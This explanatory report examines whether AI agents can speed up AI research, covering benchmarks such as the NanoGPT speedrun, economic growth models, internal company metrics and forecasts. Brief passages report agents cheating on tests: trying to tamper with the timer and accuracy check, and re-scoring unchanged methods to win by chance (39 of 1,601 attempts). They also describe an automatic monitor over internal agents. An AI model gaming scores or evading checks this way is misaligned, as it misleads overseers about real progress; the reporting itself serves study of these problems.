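If data caused much of the recent progress, the effect on a closed loop depends on how companies improved the data. AI researchers could test different ways of filtering existing text, and according to the post, Ryan Greenblatt observed that much past progress came from this kind of work. But there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed collection. AI can also generate new problems and check the solutions. Examples bought from experts are an outside input, so any progress that came from buying more of them each year would slow in a closed loop. Attributing that progress to researchers makes an estimate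 of r too high.

The supply of ordinary text is also limited. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. They add that people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. A shortage would matter less where models can generate and check their own training data, so it would probably affect some abilities much more than others.

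### When the check is a physical experiment

In a field such as biology, the outside check is often a slow experiment on cells or patients. Such experiments would make the training method in *Absolute Zero* much slower. It checks 192 solutions per training step, or 38,400 over 200 steps. If Python takes one second per check and 100 processors share the work, the checks take under seven minutes. If each check is a laboratory experiment that takes a day, 100 laboratories need more than a year. Even with unlimited laboratories, training takes at least 200 days, because each step depends on the results of the one before.

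A company could train more efficiently or replace most of the experiments with a simulation. A simulation based on well-understood physics may be almost as reliable as a game's rules. A simulation that a model has learned from past experiments is another AI judge, and the model that trains on it can learn its mistakes. The company would still need real experiments to find those mistakes, especially for designs unlike any in the data.

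## Tests of AI agents doing AI research

In the self-play experiments, people designed the training method and the models only generated data for it. Researchers have also asked AI agents to improve the method itself, or to carry out a whole research project. These tests measure three things: how well an agent does on one bounded task, how much improvement a dollar buys on a problem people have also worked on, and how much more people get done when they have AI.

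Growth models require an estimate of how much a laboratory's whole research output rises when its AI improves by a given amount. An AI that scores high on one task may raise that output only a little, because the task may be a small part of the research and somebody had to set it up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies for more direct measures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced.

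### Faster code for a small training run

Anthropic repeats the same test for every model it releases. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

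The figure of 52 is the speedup of the program, not of research. It depends on how slow the program was at the start, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. The human figure covers only a day's work, so it doesn't show how far a person would get in a month. People supplied the program, the goal and the correctness checks, and the agent could tell whether a change helped just by timing the program.

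On a program that people had already been tuning for almost two years, the best agent in a similar test gained about 1.5%.

### What a dollar buys on NanoGPT

That program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) used the contest to compare agents with people. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human produce the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

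METR first estimated how much it costs for people to make progress. Two prolific contributors estimated that they spent 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and scaled up the model's estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That excludes the cost of chips, but one contributor spent only about $3,000 on them over 18 records.

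METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran every solution that seemed to be an improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

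At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. People had put an estimated 1,650 hours into the contest, so METR concludes that agents working alone have had a minimal effect on progress there.

The horizon in dollars is uncertain because it depends heavily on how much people are assumed to spend for a 1% gain. If they spend $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they spend $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The 1.5% gain does not depend on this assumption, but it may understate what agents can do on a program that only people have tuned, because other agents had already contributed to the March record. It may also overstate the agents' useful work, because the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the gain from GPT-5.5. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling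 with knobs". One rejected change stopped training part of the network just before the network reached the target accuracy, which is of little use except for reaching that exact target.

After agents tried to cheat in early versions, METR moved the timer and the accuracy check out of their reach. It also discarded runs that started from a 2024 record, because the models seemed to remember improvements that people had published since.

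While the human records cut training time from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1% improvement took people about the same amount of work. In Jones's equation, that would put β close to zero and the returns to research r far above one. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimate covers only one doubling of speed and leaves out most of the outside research that contributors drew on.

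### Why agents run out of improvements

A company that runs an agent twice won't get twice the gain, even if the agent is better value than a person for the first $3,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can only reach the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

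Let φ (phi) be the share of all possible improvements that the agent can find. A company spends H on people and G on agents, and h and a measure how fast each kind of spending finds new improvements. Then:

share still to be found = φ · e^(−h·H − a·G) + (1−φ) · e^(−h·H)

The first term covers improvements that both people and agents can find, so spending on either reduces it. The second covers improvements that only people can find, so spending on agents doesn't affect it.

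Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, and agents can reach 40 of them and search four times as fast per dollar (h is 0.1 and a is 0.4 for each $1,000).

| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 13 | 10 |
| $3,700 | 31 | 31 |
| $7,400 | 38 | 52 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 |

The agents' expenditure horizon is $3,700. If the company spends a second $3,700, it gets 7 more improvements from agents or 21 more from people.

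The company should switch from agents to human researchers well before the horizon. After about $1,700 of spending, agents have found 20 of the 40 improvements within their reach, and from then on researchers find more per dollar. Researchers would have needed about $2,200 to find those 20, so using agents first saves about $500. The researchers then work at their usual pace, finding just under a tenth of what is left for every $1,000, so the saving stays at about $500 however long they continue.

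This differs from the growth models in earlier sections, where better AI adds to research effort for as long as the company uses it. Those models describe the state of the technology with one number, A. In the apple-picking model, two programs can be equally fast, yet the next agent can have very different opportunities to improve them, depending on whether people or other agents have tuned them.

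Agents start making progress again when a new AI model can find harder improvements. In a recursive version of the model, each generation of agents finds every improvement up to a certain difficulty, called its reach, and the total found so far determines the reach of the next generation. Suppose each extra point of reach brings two undiscovered improvements into range, and each of them adds 0.6 points to the successor's reach. A one-point gain then leads to a gain of 1.2 points in the next generation and 1.44 in the one after, and the gains keep growing. If each point brings only one improvement into range, the gains shrink to 0.6 and then 0.36. The loop could therefore accelerate for several generations and then stall where moderately difficult improvements are scarce.

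Cunningham and Shetty call the recursive version a proof of concept. They guess that agents will do better at improving prompts than at improving pre-training, where tests are more expensive. Nobody has measured how many improvements there are at each level of difficulty.

Other results fit the basic picture. In a project by Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days and kept about 20 small ones, which together improved it by about 11%. In the NanoGPT contest, two of the records credited to AI gained about 1%, while Muon, a training algorithm that people invented for the contest, gained 21%. METR's own runs fit less well. The newer AI models gained roughly as much from each doubling of spending, even into the thousands of dollars, so their progress slowed but did not clearly stop. The model also leaves out the help that agents give to people and the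 chips that experiments need.

### Agents that design training methods

Tuning a program is only one part of AI research. Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

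*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten known faults of language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, applied each one to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five tests. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the small model on a test the agents had never seen.

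For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities, which the researchers might have discovered with a single trial run.

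Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that many cheap, scored attempts can beat one untested idea from an expert. It is unknown whether agents would beat researchers who also had 150 attempts.

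In a further experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But every run began with a survey of published research, so even the agents that chose their own direction may have relied on human ideas.

People also supplied most of what made the search work. They chose the faults, the tests and the models, and they built an evaluator that kept the test questions hidden. When agents optimised a single test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. Automatic monitors checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent scored an unchanged method again to try to get a higher score by chance.

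One early trial comes closer to a model improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The work was meant to improve the successor's behavior, not its research ability, so it provides little evidence about whether the next round of improvement would go faster.

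### Choosing the next step

In all these tests, the agent had a score to guide it. Researchers usually have to decide what to try next without one. To test how well models do this, Anthropic went through records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

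Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If all decisions were of these two kinds, a model with these win rates would beat the researchers overall only if more than about two thirds were of the first kind. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments, although the judge came from the same family of models and may share their preferences.

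The researchers had also supplied the question and all the work up to each decision. A project requires many such decisions in sequence, and an agent working alone has to continue from its own earlier work, including any mistakes.

### Open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whole research projects. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

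The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated, the writing hard to follow and the conclusions far beyond what the evidence supported.

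The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own. The agents mostly went wrong after an idea failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried and dismissed six approaches to building a detector in 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later criticised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

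People supplied the question and the budget and intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the new agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The paper discloses that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. There was no human comparison. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, and a good researcher with six days might not have produced an acceptable paper either. Still, the unspent money and the early decisions suggest that more time alone would not have saved these projects.

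Newer models may do better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar games without instructions.

How much these failures matter for the feedback loop depends on what kind of research drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, agents that are good at optimising a score could speed up much of the work even with poor judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

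### Effects on people's whole output

None of these experiments measured how much more a team achieves when its members use AI. The most direct way to measure this is to assign access to AI at random. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers worked on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of tasks. The models of early 2025 slowed them down by 19%. The developers supplied the tasks and the knowledge of the code, and they decided whether the work was good enough.

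That figure is no longer current. According to Anthropic, the best Claude model of March 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and its successor a year later could complete 12-hour tasks. The trial is still a useful warning that an AI that does well on separate tasks can make its users slower. Anthropic also cites METR's research as a reason to expect developers to overestimate how much AI helps them.

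METR now considers it very difficult to measure this effect accurately in an experiment. One problem is that a trial needs people who are willing to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI may decline to take part, or withhold the tasks they want to use it for, which makes the measured effect too small. In May 2026, METR instead published a survey in which 349 technical workers estimated their own gain at a median of 1.4 to 2 times.

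Even a perfect trial would measure only how much one generation of AI helps with research. Growth models also need an estimate of how much more the next generation helps, because the feedback loop depends on that increase. To estimate it, researchers would have to repeat the trial with successive AI models, keep the supply of experimental compute fixed, and follow whole projects to the end instead of timing separate tasks.

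## Measurements inside AI companies and the threshold for acceleration

Nobody has published such a series of trials. AI companies instead publish figures on how much code AI writes, how much research it leads, how much computing power it uses and how much more employees think they get done with it. Cunningham and colleagues combined a few of these figures to test whether the feedback loop could already accelerate without more chips or staff. They concluded that it probably could not, but the margin is less than a factor of two, and some defensible estimates of the returns to research reverse the result.

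### Code that AI writes

In May 2026, Anthropic could trace more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Even the 80% figure may be an undercount, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other programs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure of 50% for new code at Google. Google's engineers work on much more than AI research, so the two percentages are a poor guide to which company has automated more of that research.

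How much AI speeds up engineers depends on how much of their time they spend writing code, not just on the share of code AI writes. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI does 80% of that writing instantly. They save 32% of their time, so they get at most 1.5 times as much done.

Anthropic also counts lines of code per engineer, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to this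 for that long, so it did not gain four years of research.

Anthropic reports that human review of the code has become a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

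Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that AI systems may misjudge AI-generated work.

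The index tracks how research work is divided between AI and people, so it doesn't measure how much gets done. Suppose AI did 26% of research tasks by itself and in unlimited amounts. In the task-based model with σ at 0.5, research effort would rise 1.8-fold if the displaced researchers could move to other tasks, and 1.35-fold if they could not. AI that needs supervision adds less on the tasks it leads, although its help with the other tasks may add more.

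Cunningham and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI announced a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference. The announcement didn't include the share itself, which must have started at 1% or less but could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The figure also measures how much compute OpenAI uses for work done by AI, not how much that work benefits the company. Still, a company is unlikely to take chips away from experiments without expecting some benefit, and Cunningham and colleagues read the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research.

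### Employees' estimates of their own gains

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the fourfold figure from Anthropic's system card for the model, consider it very likely an overestimate.

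METR (2026) asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more their work is worth to them, their team or their leadership because of AI (value). A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. In one version of the value question, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, the team would have to hire.

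Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about its 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and 37% of the sample were academics and doctoral students, whose gains may differ from those at an AI company.

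METR (2026) also examined transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they finished the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. It treats this as a soft upper limit on their overall gain, since people use AI where it helps most. Controlled trials underestimate the gain. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers kept some tasks out of its trial because they did not want to do them without AI.

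Even an accurate estimate of uplift would not be a speed of progress, because research also needs chips for experiments.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × elasticity of capability > 1

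They set the returns to research at 1 because they put the growth of both efficiency and research effort at threefold a year. They estimate the elasticity of capability, which is the gain in ECI from better algorithms, at 6.5, so 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points and a doubling adds about 4.5. They derived this estimate by comparing models' scores with their training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute.

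That leaves the gain in research effort per point, for which there is almost no direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The loop accelerates by itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

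To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues go back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out together with Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points less than Opus 4.8. Studies from that time had not clearly found any uplift, so they assume that there was none. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, the average gain per point is:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This is 9% per point, well below the threshold. To pass the test over the whole period, AI would have had to raise research effort about 12-fold. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

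### Testing the calibration

The figures that follow are a sensitivity check, calculated from the formula above. They are not estimates that Cunningham and colleagues published.

The result depends most on the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from the historical record range from 1.2 to 1.9 when they count research papers as effort. At 1.2, the threshold falls from 15% to about 13%, so a gain of 9% is still too small. At 1.9, it falls to about 8%, and the same gain is enough. The break-even value for the returns is about 1.8.

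The next table holds the elasticity at 6.5 and varies the uplift assumptions. The last column gives the returns to research needed for the loop to accelerate.

| Assumption about the uplift over 16 ECI points | Gain in effort per point | Returns needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, for all of research (as published) | 9% | 1.8 |
| Twofold, the top of METR's range for value | 4.4% | 3.6 |
| 1.4-fold, the bottom of that range | 2.1% | 7.3 |
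| Fourfold, but only for human work, which is a third of research effort | 2.9% | 5.3 |
| Fourfold, with the whole gain in the last 8 points | 19% | 0.9 |

The fourth row is probably the most important correction. Employees in the poll reported on their own output, but the formula requires the effect on people, experiments and AI combined. If people account for a third of research effort and the inputs multiply, a fourfold gain in human output raises total effort only 1.6-fold. Returns of 1.9 would then not be nearly enough to change the conclusion.

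The last row is the main reason to treat the question as still open. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the earliest of those 16 points may have helped researchers very little. If the entire gain came within the last nine points or so, the current gain per point would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and they point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's respondents expect the opposite. In one version of the question, they put AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3x in March 2025, 2x in March 2026 and 2.5x in March 2027. That is a rise of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so if the ECI keeps growing at the same pace, each point would bring them a smaller gain than before.

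Some of the reported uplift also comes from using more AI rather than better AI. A company that gives each researcher ten agents instead of one raises output without improving the model, and OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests this effect could be large. In a closed loop, inference compute can grow only by taking chips away from other uses.

A second method of estimating the gain per point gives a lower result. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the effect on total research effort is this figure times the share of the budget spent on inference for research. For example, if that share were 10%, each point would add 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its budget on inference for research. The evidence is from 2023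 and combines two studies of different tasks, so it may badly underestimate what a better coding agent is worth today.

Changing one input to the calibration can also require changing another. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth is tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would raise the returns to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%. But training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With an elasticity of 6.5, the two together would raise the ECI by about 25 points a year, far more than the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI observes. An elasticity of about 3.8 would fit the observed pace and put the threshold at 12% or 13%. Faster efficiency growth therefore does not reverse the conclusion as easily as it seems to. Slower growth in research effort would reverse it more easily, which is how Ho and Whitfill arrive at 1.9.

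The elasticity could be too high for a closed loop. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs. If that is right, a company with fixed training compute would get fewer ECI points from each new idea, and each point would have to help research more for progress to accelerate.

### The observed pace of progress

If AI were already speeding up its own development, measurements of its abilities should eventually show it. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace has been roughly steady since the change. AI doing research can hardly explain the change, because it came ten months before Claude Code was released, and Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's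 code at the time.

A steady rise in this index still means exponential growth. At an elasticity of 6.5, gaining 14 or 15 points a year is equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute every year. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the index would gain more points each year than the year before.

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic, they now double roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. But Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks, so this test could not detect whether progress has sped up since then.

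Anthropic looked for a speed-up in its own progress and reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of pace that it could attribute to AI. This may conflict with a METR estimate, cited on an undated Globaia page, that progress at one laboratory has about doubled. Globaia says METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The estimate is weak evidence until METR's method is clear, because a laboratory can also double its pace by adding chips and staff.

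In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam sees the steady trends as a reason for doubt and reads the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. Naam also used Claude to convert Anthropic's own ECI score for Mythos Preview to Epoch AI's public scale, which made the model's jump look less impressive. The conversion may contain errors, because at least one converted score does not match the published one.

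Naam is right that the public record contains no clear sign of an explosion, but the feedback could strengthen considerably before anyone noticed it there. If the fourfold uplift is real and human work makes up a third of research effort, total effort rises by 59%. If improvements then arrive 59% faster, efficiency grows 5.7-fold a year instead of threefold, which adds about four ECI points a year. If λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work, it adds about two. The extra points would appear only after companies had trained and released models that benefited from the faster research.

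This reply can explain steady trends only for a while. If Anthropic's employees were right about their uplift in March 2026, and other companies have made similar gains, the index should rise by about 16 to 19 points a year once the models developed with that uplift are released. If it keeps rising by 14 or 15 points a year while training compute grows as before, either the uplift is smaller than employees believe or it matters less for research than they think.

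### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think AI companies could feasibly collect and share. Each item would improve one part of the calibration.

| Data | What it would help to estimate | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in efficiency | It determines the returns to research, which can reverse the verdict |
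| Yearly spending on staff, experiments and inference for research | Growth in research effort | The returns depend on it just as much |
| A price index for research inputs | How much effort the money buys | Compute gets cheaper quickly, while wages do not |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | Elasticity of capability | Gains that need larger runs would stop in a closed loop |
| Trials that compare successive models | Gain in effort per ECI point | This is the least certain number in the condition |

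Trials are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a manager answers 10% for researchers, 20% for compute and 80% for both, neither input helps much without the other, and adding AI researchers alone would soon leave too little compute for their experiments. If the answer is 60% for researchers alone, fixed compute is a much smaller obstacle. METR likewise recommends surveying managers, whose answers may be less biased than employees' estimates of their own gains.

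Other measurements would track automation as it happens. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14, several of which relate directly to the speed of the feedback loop. One is the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than people, which could rise as AI takes over researchers' work. Another is how a company divides its compute among training, experiments and internal inference. Software could also record how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and checking its output would be stronger evidence of automation than a benchmark score.

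The number of researchers is easier to report, but readers are more likely to misinterpret it. Researchers may become more valuable shortly before full automation because AI makes each of them more productive, so a company could hire more of them while AI takes over most of their current tasks.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want companies to record how many AI-generated outputs have defects, how long the defects take to find and how much human review the outputs had. They propose this mainly for safety, but defects also affect speed, since an error that goes unnoticed for months can undo part of the apparent gain. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, while a second system passed about 50 high-priority cases a week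 to people. A record of defects would help show whether so little human attention is enough.

Companies may not want to publish all of this, because figures on compute or on AI's role in major decisions could reveal their strategy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, while independent researchers estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

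Anthropic has asked other AI companies to publish comparable figures regularly. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic released its own index alongside three measurements of the pace of development. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold for any of its metrics at which it would limit automation. The gain in research effort per ECI point could be a candidate for such a threshold, and a company could re-estimate it with every new model. Cunningham and colleagues consider tracking the full condition arguably the most important empirical task in judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur.

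## Forecasts and what each one holds fixed

A company that tracked this condition with every new model would know how strong its feedback loop is now. It would still have to guess when AI will take over the rest of the research and how far progress will go afterwards. Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events, none of which guarantees the others. Some give a date for automation, when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. Others are about acceleration, a rise in the pace of progress by some stated factor, or about general AI, which matches people at nearly all mental work.

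### From an equation to a percentage

To turn a growth model into a forecast, the forecaster has to choose which inputs the model explains and which it takes as given. The forecaster then projects the given inputs, such as the number of chips, and estimates how much of the research AI can do at each level of capability. Most of these numbers are uncertain, so the forecaster gives each one a range. A computer draws a value from every range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. If the pace of progress triples in 2,000 of 10,000 runs, the forecast probability of a tripling is 20%. That percentage doesn't account for the chance that the equations are wrong or that an input taken as given departs from its projection. The main way to check for both problems is to compare the runs with what happens later.

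Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, an early example, built on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much compute it would take to train the equivalent of a human brain, and gave a median date of 2050 for general AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson kept Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement and added the feedback from automated research. He measured compute as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. He split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them.

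Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and AI crosses the gap in three and a half years without feedback, and sooner with it. Davidson gave roughly even odds that the step from 20% to 100% would take less than three years.

### Three years of progress in one

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) has a much narrower scope. Its simulation starts on the day a company deploys AI that can do all AI research, and it holds the stock of chips fixed from then on. The three main uncertain inputs are how much faster software improves right after deployment, the returns to research (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happen in one year.

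A rough calculation, using round figures instead of the simulation's ranges, shows what this outcome requires. If a year of progress includes the usual gains from new chips, three years amount to a gain of 13.5³, or about 2,460-fold. At its usual 3-fold a year, software alone would take 7.1 years to gain that much. To do it in one year with λ at 0.5, software progress has to start at about 3 times today's pace if r is 2, 7 times if r is 1, and 18 times if r is 0.7.

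Three years of progress can therefore fit into one even if the loop is fading, as long as the initial jump is large enough, so Davidson and Houlden's 60% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. Eth and Davidson had earlier guessed that the jump would be between three- and sixfold. With a jump of that size, three years of progress fit into one if r is 2 but not if r is 1, so the result depends on the same uncertain returns as the closed-loop models.

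The 60% also depends on the limits of software. If software could improve only a thousandfold, no initial speed or value of r would be enough. The estimate of these limits came from interviews about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. One of the two authors, replying to a critic online, called the estimates "especially speculative" and said it was fair to want a much wider range, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. A wider range could also include lower limits, so its effect on the 60% is unclear.

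Like the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, the forecast gives no date. It applies only if full automation happens.

### Forecasts driven by compute and investment

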